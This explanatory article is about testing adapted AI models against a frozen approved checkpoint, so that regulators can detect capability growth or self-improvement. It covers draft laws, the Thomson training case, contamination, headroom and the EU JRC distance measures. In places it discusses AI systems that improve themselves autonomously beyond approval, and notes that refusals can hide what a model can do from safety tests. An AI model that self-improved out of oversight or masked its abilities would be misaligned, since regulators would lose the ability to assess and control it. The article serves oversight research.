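# Testing adapted AI models for capability growth against a frozen reference checkpoint

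## What the test compares and why a frozen copy is kept

A frozen reference checkpoint is a stored copy of an AI model or system as it was when a regulator or developer approved it for use. Testers can run that copy beside the deployed version, which may have changed since approval through further training, stored memory or edits to the software around it. If the deployed version scores much higher on the same tests under the same conditions, it has probably gained abilities that nobody assessed at approval. This comparison could help enforce a rule that allows an AI system to adapt to its work but forbids it to improve itself.

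Adaptation and improvement are hard to tell apart by inspection, because both can happen through ordinary use. An assistant that stores a customer's preferred invoice format has adapted, and few people would want to forbid that. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a harder case, in which a coding system helps a security researcher and becomes skilled in exploit techniques (methods for turning a software flaw into a break-in) as a side effect of getting better at the legitimate work. The coding system differs from the invoice assistant in how much it can do that it could not do before, and that gain has to be measured.

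### Proposals that need a line

The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says that nobody should design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", copy themselves or resist shutdown. It does not define self-improvement. Taken literally, the clause could cover an assistant that edits its own notes after a bad answer, since better notes lead to better answers. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) is narrower. It opposes "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" (in which each improved system helps produce the next) when nobody has the means to monitor and halt the system.

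In September 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna planned a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, relayed this from CNBC's account of a summary, not from the bill's text. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. An inspector might find a changed shutdown control in a log, but would have to measure the model's capabilities to tell whether it had improved.

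The most detailed wording is in the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft by the campaign group ControlAI. It defines an AI system as one "capable of adapting its behaviour" in ways that its developers did not fully specify in advance. Because every AI system adapts under that definition, the draft targets "material" improvement in four skills rather than adaptation itself: cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. An improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" for the skill. Ministers could prescribe "evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators" that count as evidence of material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence.

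The definition of "material" in ControlAI's draft gives no starting point for measuring an increase. One expert might compare a system with last month's version and another with the version first released, and they could disagree without either having made a mistake. A frozen reference checkpoint would fix the starting point at the approved version. The draft also bans automated AI research and development, and a prosecutor would need no score to prove that offence. The prosecutor would look at whether a human had specified or approved the direction of the research beforehand. On the day the MP Alex Sobel was to present the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it and that it was unlikely to become law.

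Some restrictions don't require a comparison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would forbid any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. Because this limits the level of ability, a tester could check it on the deployed system alone. But a system approved as a modest office assistant could grow until it was just short of that limit, and only a rule about growth would apply to it before it got there.

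No law or company policy yet appears to base a ban on the whole procedure, in which a stored copy and a deployed system take the same tests and a large enough gap counts as a breach. Existing European and company rules impose lesser duties, such as a new assessment, for certain changes. The evidence on whether the procedure would work therefore comes from cases in which people ran or specified only some of the steps, for other purposes. More evidence may follow if Congress passes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the US government track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

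### What can change after approval

A modern AI system is built around a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts. A checkpoint, in the usual sense, is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and control loops. The same weights can do much more in a good scaffold than in a poor one, because a model that can run code and read the error messages can try again after a failure.

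This matters for what testers store. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, note that the weights of deployed language models usually stay fixed and that much of the change in self-updating agents happens elsewhere. They write the agent at step *t* as

A(t) = (Θ(t), M(t), T(t), W(t)),

where Θ stands for the weights and other state on the model's side, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow, including how several agents pass work to one another. A saved copy of the weights alone would leave out three of the four.

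Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning, meaning adaptation after deployment, into three levels by where the change is stored. The first is in-context learning. Earlier turns of a conversation accumulate in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and later answers draw on them, but only until the session ends.

At the second level, the system writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions. Chatbot memory works this way, and so do the files of reusable skills that some agents keep. The weights are still fixed, so a tester who compared only the weights would find no change, even if the system had collected working attack scripts.

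Experience alters the system's parameters only at the third level. Pacchiardi and colleagues count an agent's architecture among these parameters, along with the weights of its model. They describe changes to weights after deployment as an area of active research, whereas context and memory features are already in wide use. One system can combine several levels, and the second and third can run separately for each user or centrally for everybody. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off fine-tuning by a user (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) and new versions from the developer, because those are deliberate changes, not continuous adaptation. A comparison with a stored copy also works for those changes.

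In the same paper's notation, z(s,t) is the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s*. The system's answer to an input *x* is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x), which depends on the state as well as the input. A system is frozen in the strict sense only if z(s,t) always equals the initial state z(0,0). A stored copy with fixed weights but a working memory fails that condition because it will adapt during the test. Testers therefore have to return the copy to its stored state between runs. They also have to switch off lasting updates in the deployed version, or it will learn from the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose much the same for simulated trials, where evaluators would suspend learning at regular intervals and measure the system before letting it continue.

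### One cycle of the test

The quantity that testers want is the capability delta,

D = S(adapted) − S(reference),

where S is the score on a given test under given conditions. D measures what a system is able to do, and not what goals it has or how it tends to behave.

The cycle starts on the day of approval, when the developer stores the system's weights, memory, tools and workflow settings, along with a record of the test conditions. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, would let an inspector confirm later that the copy is the original. The developer keeps the whole system, not just its score, because test conditions change over time. Suppose the system solved 40% of a set of tasks at approval with ten minutes for each task, and that a year later the testers allow thirty minutes and the adapted system solves 52%. The gain over the old score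 is 12 points. If the stored copy solves 50% when it also has thirty minutes, the adapted system's gain is only 2 points, and the longer time limit accounts for the other 10. Testers can also run the stored copy on tests that did not exist at approval, for which there is no old score.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A sensible choice of benchmarks starts with the restricted skills and extends beyond the area in which the system has been working. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to research in which adding computer code to a model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language, and warn that continual learning may carry gains across fields in the same way. They also worry about lopsided specialisation, where one skill grows while others decay. A single average over all the tests could then show a D of zero for a system that had become much better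 at cyberattack and worse at everything else, so each restricted skill needs its own D. Each test also needs headroom, the distance between the reference's score and the highest possible score. If the approved system already solves 97% of the tasks, no adapted version can show a gain of more than 3 percentage points, whatever it has learned.

Both versions then take the tests. Their scores depend partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, more tools, extra computing time or fine-tuning. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test run shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. If testers improve the prompts for the adapted version but reuse old ones for the stored copy, part of D comes from the difference in prompts. Refusals can also distort D. An approved version scores zero on a break-in task if it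 refuses to attempt it, while an adapted version with weakened safeguards may attempt the task and succeed with no more skill than before. Testers therefore need to get past both versions' refusals before they read D as a change in ability. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the summary from Sanders and Casar has a similar effect in law, since it covers abilities that a little extra work would bring out.

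The testers get an estimate of D, with some uncertainty. In an invented example with 500 tasks, the reference solves 300 and the adapted system solves 330, so the estimate of D is 6 percentage points. The adapted system solves 80 tasks that the reference failed and fails 50 that the reference solved. If the testers treat the tasks as a random sample of the skill, the 95% confidence interval for D runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points.

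Suppose the breach threshold, the size of D at which the rule requires action, is 5 points. The estimate is above the threshold, but the interval includes values on both sides of it. If the rule uses only the estimate, there is a breach. If the regulator must show that the gain exceeds 5 points, there is no breach yet, because the lower end of the interval is only 1.6. If the developer must show that the gain is below 5 points, the developer fails. The data are the same in each case, so whoever writes the rule has to decide who bears the burden of proof as well as where to set the threshold.

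A gain over the threshold also does not prove *self*-improvement. D is the same whether the system rewrote its own tools or an engineer installed better ones. Enforcing a rule against autonomous improvement therefore requires a record of where the change came from. The update loop that Chen and colleagues describe indicates what to log: the agent's actions, the feedback on them, the candidate updates, the choice among them and the final update.

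If D is clearly below the threshold, the system continues in use until the next test. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test after every step of adaptation, but consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and differently for each user. When tests are done at intervals, it is important to keep comparing the system with the version first approved, since small gains can add up unnoticed if each test uses the previous version as its baseline. Their deeper objection is that a test describes the system on only one day, and in some systems small differences in state or input might quickly grow into large differences in behaviour, as they do in weather. They therefore argue for forecasting how a system will change as well as measuring its current state. The comparison with weather is so far an analogy, and they treat how severe the problem is in real systems as an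 open empirical question.

When D is too close to the threshold to call, or above it for a reason that may be harmless, the natural response is to reassess the system with more tasks and stronger elicitation. If that confirms a breach, the operator can halt the system or roll it back to the stored copy, which is the copy's second use. Restoring the weights would undo a change at the third level of continual learning but not at the second, so the operator also has to reset memory, tools and workflow. Even a full reset may not be enough, because an agent's notes and skills can spread to shared files and to other agents. Chen and colleagues found little evidence so far on repairing such descendants, or on what happens once the agent starts adapting again.

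## Thomson: a continually trained model measured against its starting checkpoint

In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, described Thomson, a model it had made by training another developer's model further. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave the starting model and Thomson the same prompts, tools and grading, and published both sets of scores. They wanted to show that the training had worked without damaging other skills, and no rule limited how much the model could gain. A breach test would make the same comparison, with the starting model as the reference and Thomson as the adapted system.

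The team started from Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. They first edited and retrained it to follow a written set of principles when answering questions on contested political topics, and called the result Snowdon. They then trained the model on 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) selected from more than 19 trillion. Roughly a third of this text came from curated company documents, another third was synthetic text based on those documents, and the rest was general material included to preserve existing skills. Some general skills still declined, so the team blended the new weights with the weights from before this stage, which recovered most of the loss. Next, they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and then used reinforcement learning, in which automated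 judges rewarded good work on tasks such as legal research. The final training run took three weeks and less than $450,000 of computing, while the whole development programme cost about $40 million.

Chen, Parker and colleagues write that an evaluation of such a model has to establish "what changed relative to the starting checkpoint", both in the abilities the training targeted and in those it did not. They include untargeted abilities because of forgetting. Training on law might weaken a model's coding, for example, and a legal test would not reveal it. A breach test needs the same breadth, but to detect skills that grew without anyone intending it.

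### Gains and losses

The evaluations fall into six groups:

- professional tests in law, tax and journalism
- research tasks in which the model uses tools and writes a long report with citations
- general-purpose tests in nine categories, such as maths and coding
- a study in which 35 legal editors compared answers without knowing which system wrote them
- tests of how much the model gains from extra computation at the time of answering
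- safety tests with 11,167 risky or misleading prompts.

The editors' study doesn't measure how much Thomson's capabilities changed from Qwen's, because it compared Thomson with OpenAI and Anthropic systems that had different tools, and never with Qwen. The other groups include scores for both Thomson and Qwen, and the table shows some of these in percent.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Change |
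|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work by AI agents) | 70.6 | 85.7 | +15.1 |
| Law, average of ten categories | 73.3 | 78.4 | +5.1 |
| Tax, average of two categories | 81.9 | 85.1 | +3.2 |
| Long context (work with very long texts) | 53.0 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
| Instruction following | 85.6 | 91.4 | +5.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 24.8 | 28.5 | +3.7 |
| Maths | 94.9 | 94.0 | −0.9 |
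| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks, part of coding) | 54.0 | 48.3 | −5.7 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 |

The average over all 24 categories rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but a regulator should not treat all 5.5 points as growth in ability. The political neutrality category alone contributes 1.9 of them, and it measures how the model tends to answer, not what it can do. Some of the smaller changes in the table may also be sampling error.

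The 22.3-point gain on long context is probably not a real change in ability, though it looks like the most dramatic one. Snowdon already scored 74.6 after a change of values that took about 210 hours of processor time, compared with almost 88,000 for Thomson. Such a light edit is unlikely to have added so much skill. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B, another of the starting models, scored 73.8 without any extra training. The large Qwen model's score of 53.0 therefore most likely understates what it could do. Without this category, the average gain on general-purpose tests falls from about 3 points to less than 1. In a breach test, a poor run by the reference would count against the adapted system, so when a gain is surprisingly large, testers should check the reference's result as carefully as the new one.

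The measured gain also depends on which checkpoint is used as the starting point. In the legal research tasks, factuality measures how many of a report's claims its citations support. Chen, Parker and colleagues describe a rise from 0.71 to 0.83 as one of the largest improvements, but 0.71 is Snowdon's score, and the original Qwen model scored 0.85. It seems that the change of values damaged this skill and that later training mostly repaired it. On the Harvey benchmark, Thomson gained 29.4 points over Snowdon but only 15.1 over Qwen. If a regulator had approved Qwen and the developer had stored only Snowdon, the developer could report a gain nearly twice as large as the gain over the approved model. If the developer had instead stored an intermediate checkpoint that had improved on Qwen, the reported gain would be too small.

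Extra computation also changes the size of the gain. The team had each model write three answers and then combine them into a fourth. Over four groups of tasks, this raised Qwen's average by 6.1 points and Thomson's by 2.0. Thomson was about 6.8 points ahead when each model answered once, and about 2.7 points ahead when both used the longer procedure. With a breach threshold of 5 points, whether Thomson crossed it would depend on which procedure the rule prescribed. Both comparisons are fair in that the two models had equal conditions. Qwen could apparently already achieve much of what training had added by using about four times as much computation per answer.

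### Which tests a breach rule would add

Targeted tests show whether the adaptation worked. For Thomson, these are the tests of law, tax and journalism, where the developer's goal was a large gain. A rule that permits adaptation would have to allow most of that gain. If the rule applied a single threshold of 5 points to every test, Thomson would be in breach because it had improved at legal work.

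Untargeted tests show spillover, meaning changes in skills that nobody set out to train. Chen, Parker and colleagues had not expected their method to improve performance outside its main focus, but the score on GDPval, a set of 220 work tasks from 44 occupations, rose from 89.4 to 93.5, for example. They welcome this as a sign that the method is sound. A regulator might be less pleased, because the developer could not have predicted the training's full effect from its purpose. The spillover in Thomson looks modest if we set aside the doubtful long-context score, and coding got worse.

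Neither kind of test shows whether the system has crossed a limit on dangerous abilities. That requires tasks that test the restricted skills themselves, such as cyberattack and the other three in ControlAI's draft bill. Thomson's published evaluations don't include such tasks. Its safety tests score how the model responds to risky requests, and the pass rate fell slightly, from 95.93% for Qwen to 93.35% for Thomson, with both models in reasoning mode (working through a problem before answering). Because these tests measure behaviour, a model that had learned to write much better attack code could still pass all of them by refusing.

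The other scores are only weak evidence about restricted skills. The drop on Terminal-Bench gives some reason to doubt that Thomson became better at cyberattack, since breaking into a computer usually involves command-line work. But the benchmark doesn't test finding flaws in software, and a model might improve at that while getting worse at the benchmark's tasks. The results are even weaker evidence about manipulation. Thomson's writing score rose by 2.4 points, but that may not make it more persuasive. A breach test would therefore keep the targeted and untargeted tests that Thomson already has, and add direct tests of each restricted skill, set up so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

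### How CapTrack sorts the changes

To watch for damage during training, the Thomson team used *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that some team members had helped develop. *CapTrack* combines 28 existing benchmarks and sorts what they measure into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do when prompted ideally, such as recalling facts or reasoning. WILL covers what it does by default, including how readily it refuses and how long its answers are. HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as by keeping to a required format or using tools correctly.

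Only the CAN group closely matches a capability delta, but testers have good reason to measure the others. If an adapted system starts to answer questions it used to refuse, the change belongs under WILL, though it may look like new knowledge. If it gets better at producing the format a grading program requires, the change belongs under HOW. The groups are not always easy to separate. Better tool use, for example, makes an agent more capable in practice regardless of what it knows, so testers would have to count it when measuring cyberattack skill.

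Thede and colleagues applied CapTrack to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, before and after further training on legal or medical data. They found that standard knowledge tests could miss large changes. After training on legal data, one Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. Default behaviour also changed a great deal. Gemma models became far more likely to refuse requests that left out some details, and their compliance fell by 54.9% after instruction fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

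The training method mattered more than the subject of the training data. With the same amount and mix of data, instruction fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.66% on average, while DPO lowered them by less than 3%. General data did not reliably cause less damage than legal data, and larger models were not consistently more stable. A regulator therefore could not safely exempt an update from testing just because its data looked harmless or the model was large.

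CapTrack would need bands for gains that match its bands for losses before anyone could use it in a breach test to detect growth. Thede and colleagues designed it to measure losses, which it grades from "none" to "catastrophic". Any result better than a 1% loss counts as "none", so a model that had doubled its score would get the same label as one that had not changed.

The scale also uses relative change, which is the change as a percentage of the starting score. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% gain, while a rise from 80% to 85% counts as a gain of about 6%. On a medical test of classifying causal claims, a small Gemma model improved by almost 350%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model must have started at about 22% or lower, and the size of the gain mostly reflects that weak start. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that the measure makes models with high starting scores look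 more stable than they are. A breach rule based on relative change would treat weak systems more strictly than strong ones for the same gain in points.

### Headroom

Headroom also limits gains measured in points. If the reference scores 94%, an adapted system can gain at most 6 points, so it can't reach a breach threshold of 7. Thomson and Qwen both scored 98.3% on a test of customer service for a telecoms company. The largest possible gain was 1.7 points, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from the lack of change. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen scored 24.8%, which left room for a gain of about 75 points, so a regulator can learn something from the actual gain of 3.7.

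Models can reach the top of a benchmark faster than regulators write rules. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", reports that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. He had predicted 32% by the end of that year. A reference checkpoint frozen when models were weak has a low score, which leaves room to measure growth. But a top model approved today would start near the maximum score, so a rule that named FrontierMath as its test would barely constrain it.

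The true ceiling can also be lower than 100%, because some tasks are faulty. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks in a popular coding benchmark, choosing ones that an OpenAI model often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. Some had a hidden check for a function name not given in the task, for example. If no model could solve the flawed tasks honestly, the ceiling would be near 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so they would have had less than 3 points left to gain, not 19. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and Thomson's evaluations use it, but in a later audit OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken too.

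Testers can restore headroom by using harder tasks. Even on an old benchmark, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), much of the useful information comes from a few items that are still difficult and have not leaked into training data. If testers pick those items from the ones the reference failed, they should run the reference on them again, since it will have failed some by chance.

### False gains from contaminated tests

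Contamination means that a model has been exposed to test items, or their answers, before the test. If both versions were exposed before approval, much of the effect cancels out of the capability delta, although it leaves less room for scores to rise. Exposure after approval is a greater danger for a breach test, because the adapted system may have trained on the items or stored them in its memory, while the frozen copy cannot have done either.

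*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how large a false gain can be. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six entire benchmarks. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average across those benchmarks, and it scored 40.0% instead of 21.7% on a 2025 mathematics contest. On two of the six benchmarks, it outscored a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples. Real leaks are usually less blatant, but half of that 10.8-point gain would still exceed many plausible thresholds.

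The developer's own training records would not expose the problem, because the usual measurements during training look the same whether a model is learning a skill or learning the test (*Evaluation Blindness*, 2026). OpenAI found its evidence by questioning models directly. A Google model, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the task and its solution. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling the software's release notes.

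Memory creates the same risk without any training. An assistant that helped a user with a benchmark problem last month may have saved the solution in its notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore counts an improvement as continual learning only if it carries over to tasks beyond the remembered ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports experiments with a practical way to check this, which is to copy an agent's stored memories or skills before learning and after each of five opportunities to update them, then test every copy on episodes the agent had not seen. A breach test could copy and test a deployed assistant's memory in the same way.

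To try to prevent contamination, the Thomson team removed documents that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test item before choosing its training documents. This catches copied text but not reworded versions of the same problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for such rewordings. A filter of the same kind removed only 6.09% of those they found for a competitive programming benchmark and 0.10% for a benchmark of short Python exercises.

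The usual remedy is to test on held-out items, which testers keep out of the training data, but training on similar items can raise scores on these too. Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded items from one half only. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. In a more realistic trial, where only 4 training examples in 10,000 were rewordings, scores on held-out items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The model had learned something about the puzzles' style that helped it solve new ones of the same type. It did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because its answers there were close to guesswork from the start.

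Held-out items from the same benchmark are therefore not enough, and testers should also use a different benchmark for the same skill. A gain on both is probably a general improvement. If the gain appears on only one, the regulator has to decide how much it matters. A narrow gain on puzzles may not matter at all, but if the benchmark consists of realistic break-ins, a system that has improved only at that type of break-in is still more dangerous than before.

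Test items written after the adapted system's last update offer better protection. Thomson Reuters had legal and tax experts write more than 11,000 items for 20 private benchmarks, which it froze and numbered by version so that it could test later models on the same questions. The company also kept most of the benchmarks used to steer training separate from those in its final evaluation. These precautions suit a developer that wants accurate information about its own product. Under a breach rule, the same developer would have a motive to choose model versions that score just below the threshold, so somebody else would have to write and hold the items.

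Generating items automatically would cost less than paying experts to write them. *GDPevo* (2026) describes a pipeline that can quickly regenerate a benchmark of business tasks for agents that learn from experience. But an agent that had practised on earlier batches might learn patterns in the generator's output, much as Olmo 3 learned the style of the puzzles.

New items can also favour the adapted system because it has more recent information. For example, a question about software released last month covers something absent from the frozen copy's training data. Testers can avoid this by writing new problems that need only old facts, or by giving both versions the recent information. They can then run both versions on the old public items and the new private ones. If the adapted system is 10 points ahead on the old items and 2 points on the new ones, and the two sets are similar in content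 and difficulty, most of the 10-point lead probably came from exposure to the old items.

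## The Joint Research Centre's two measures of change in a modified model

Thomson's developers reported changes in 24 categories, and a regulator who wanted a single verdict would need a rule for combining them. Pacchiardi, Burden and two colleagues (2025) propose ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The study discusses when a modified model should count as a new one under the EU AI Act. The Act places duties on the provider of each general-purpose model, so a new model can bring new duties. The proposed methods test for change of any kind, whereas a breach test checks for growth.

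The Act already has a test for changes to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the first official assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This test doesn't transfer well to general-purpose models, because they have no single intended purpose. There is also usually no first assessment to compare with, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. A frozen reference checkpoint would provide a point of comparison, but somebody would still have to assess it.

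Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. They consider only the model, not scaffolds. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) draw much the same boundary between model and system, and count a stored system prompt or a searchable database as part of the wider system.

### From test answers to a capability profile

Pacchiardi and colleagues' preferred approach starts with a capability profile, a short list of numbers that gives the model's level in each of several broad skills. The levels come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Its 18 rubrics each describe how much a question demands of one skill or one kind of knowledge, on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above.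 For example, a puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that somebody has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its labels correlated at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the rubric, with the levels that five people had agreed on. Testers then run a model on the questions and sort its answers by demand level, one skill at a time. For each skill they drop any question that demands more of some other skill, since a failure there might have a different cause. The success rate usually falls as the demand rises, and the testers fit a curve to it:

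P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where *d* is the demand level, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *a* is the model's ability. When *d* equals *a*, the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 questions remained after the filter, and Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3.

Llama's average score on the same questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that if they had copied the 699 hardest questions many times over, the average would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not have changed. This helps when comparing a model with a frozen copy, since testers will need to replace old or leaked questions and will want to keep the same scale. Each profile also depends only on one model's results, so the reference's levels don't shift when new models appear.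 Testers do need to freeze the demand labels along with the reference, because a different annotating model might assign a different level to the same question.

A profile is useful only if the demand levels are related to success on other tasks. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor for each model that used a question's demand levels to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, reports that ADeLe routinely reached 0.85 or higher. That is somewhat generous given the figures that the ADeLe Team published in 2026. Scores on unfamiliar tasks for 15 models were all well above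 guessing, but they ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, and only GPT-4o's reached 0.85.

Headroom is a problem even though the scale is open-ended. Adding harder questions would solve it in principle, but the first version of the test has only 19 usable questions at level 5 for attention and search. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, already averaged 5.33 across the skills in the companion study. With so few questions at or above that level, much of the estimate comes from extending the curve. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since it built this version and has called for help defining new versions.

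### Two distances, and why they ignore direction

For the legal question, Pacchiardi and colleagues reduce the 18 dimensions to four broad skills from the companion study:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They then measure the distance between the original model's levels, C(o), and the altered model's levels, C(a). One option is the L1 distance, which adds up the size of the change in every skill:

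L1 = |C(o,1) − C(a,1)| + … + |C(o,n) − C(a,n)|.

The other is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest single change:

L∞ = max |C(o,i) − C(a,i)|.

Suppose a model scores (3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1) on four skills, and further training changes the scores to (3.4, 3.2, 2.5, 3.1). The first score rises by 0.4 and the third falls by 0.3, so L1 is 0.7 and L∞ is 0.4.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every skill and because successive changes add up. If one update had raised the first skill by 0.4 and a later update had lowered the third by 0.3, the L1 distances for the two steps would sum to the total L1 distance of 0.7. The L∞ distances for the steps are the same, but the total L∞ distance is only 0.4. L1 distances add up in this way only if no skill reverses direction. If the second update had instead undone the first, the two steps would sum to 0.8, while a direct comparison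 with the frozen copy would correctly give zero.

Neither distance can be used to enforce a limit on growth, because both count losses as well as gains. The table compares the example with two other possible results of retraining the same model.

| Altered version | New levels | L1 | L∞ | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and loss | (3.4, 3.2, 2.5, 3.1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Losses only | (3.0, 2.9, 2.4, 3.1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
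| Gains only | (3.4, 3.5, 2.8, 3.1) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

By either distance the three versions have changed equally, though one has become weaker at two skills and another stronger at two. This makes sense for Pacchiardi and colleagues' purpose, because a badly damaged model may also need new documentation. A breach test needs a signed measure such as

G = max(0, C(a,1) − C(o,1)) + … + max(0, C(a,n) − C(o,n)),

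which adds the gains and ignores the losses. Simply adding all the changes with their signs would give only 0.1 in the original example, because the loss would hide most of the gain. G keeps the additive property that made L1 attractive, under the same condition. But it treats a gain of 0.1 in each of four skills like a gain of 0.4 in one, so a regulator might want to limit the largest single gain as well.

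These totals also depend on how finely the tester divides the skills. The companion study's experiments used six scales for the four skills: two for comprehension and expression, two for reasoning, and one for each of the other two skills. If both reasoning scales rise by 0.3, they add 0.6 to L1 and to G, whereas a single reasoning scale would add about 0.3. A rule would have to fix the list of scales in advance, or a developer could lower its total by merging scales.

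The practical importance of a gain of 0.4 is hard to judge. Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the scale against people, so that one person in 10^*l* could solve a task at level *l*. A model that moved from 3.0 to 3.4 would then have gone from tasks that one person in 1,000 can solve to tasks that about one in 2,500 can. The calibration is still a proposal, and the top of the scale would need extrapolation, because testing a level-5 task directly would take around 100,000 people. For now, the best guide is a comparison between known models. The Llama model with 90 billion parameters averaged 3.63, and the one with 405 billion averaged 3.73.

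The four skills are also too general for a rule about dangerous abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profile distances are unsuitable if an improvement on a few specific tasks should count, as it would under a limit on cyberattack skill. Zhou and colleagues designed their process so that others could add scales, and a regulator could commission a rubric for each restricted skill. The capability delta would then be the difference between the two versions' levels on the scale for that skill, with no need to add it to anything else.

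### Agreement on individual answers

A profile records how often a model succeeds at each level of difficulty, but not on which questions. For example, on ten equally hard questions with four options each, the original model might answer only the first five correctly and the altered model only the last five. Both would have a success rate of 50%, and therefore the same profile, even though their answers differed on every question.

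For differences of this sort, Pacchiardi and colleagues turn to CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. CAPA therefore compares the observed agreement, O, with the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate, E:

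κ = (O − E) / (1 − E).

To find O, a tester takes each question, multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds the products, and averages the result over all questions. The expected agreement is

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)m,

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The first term covers agreement on right answers and the other covers agreement on the same wrong answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and a negative value means less than that.

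If the tester sees only the chosen answers, each of those answers gets a probability of 1. Suppose that on ten four-option questions the original model is right six times, the altered model is right seven times, and they choose the same option on eight. Then O is 0.8, E is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.46, and κ is 0.34/0.54, or about 0.63. κ is −0.5 for the two models with equal profiles that never agreed.

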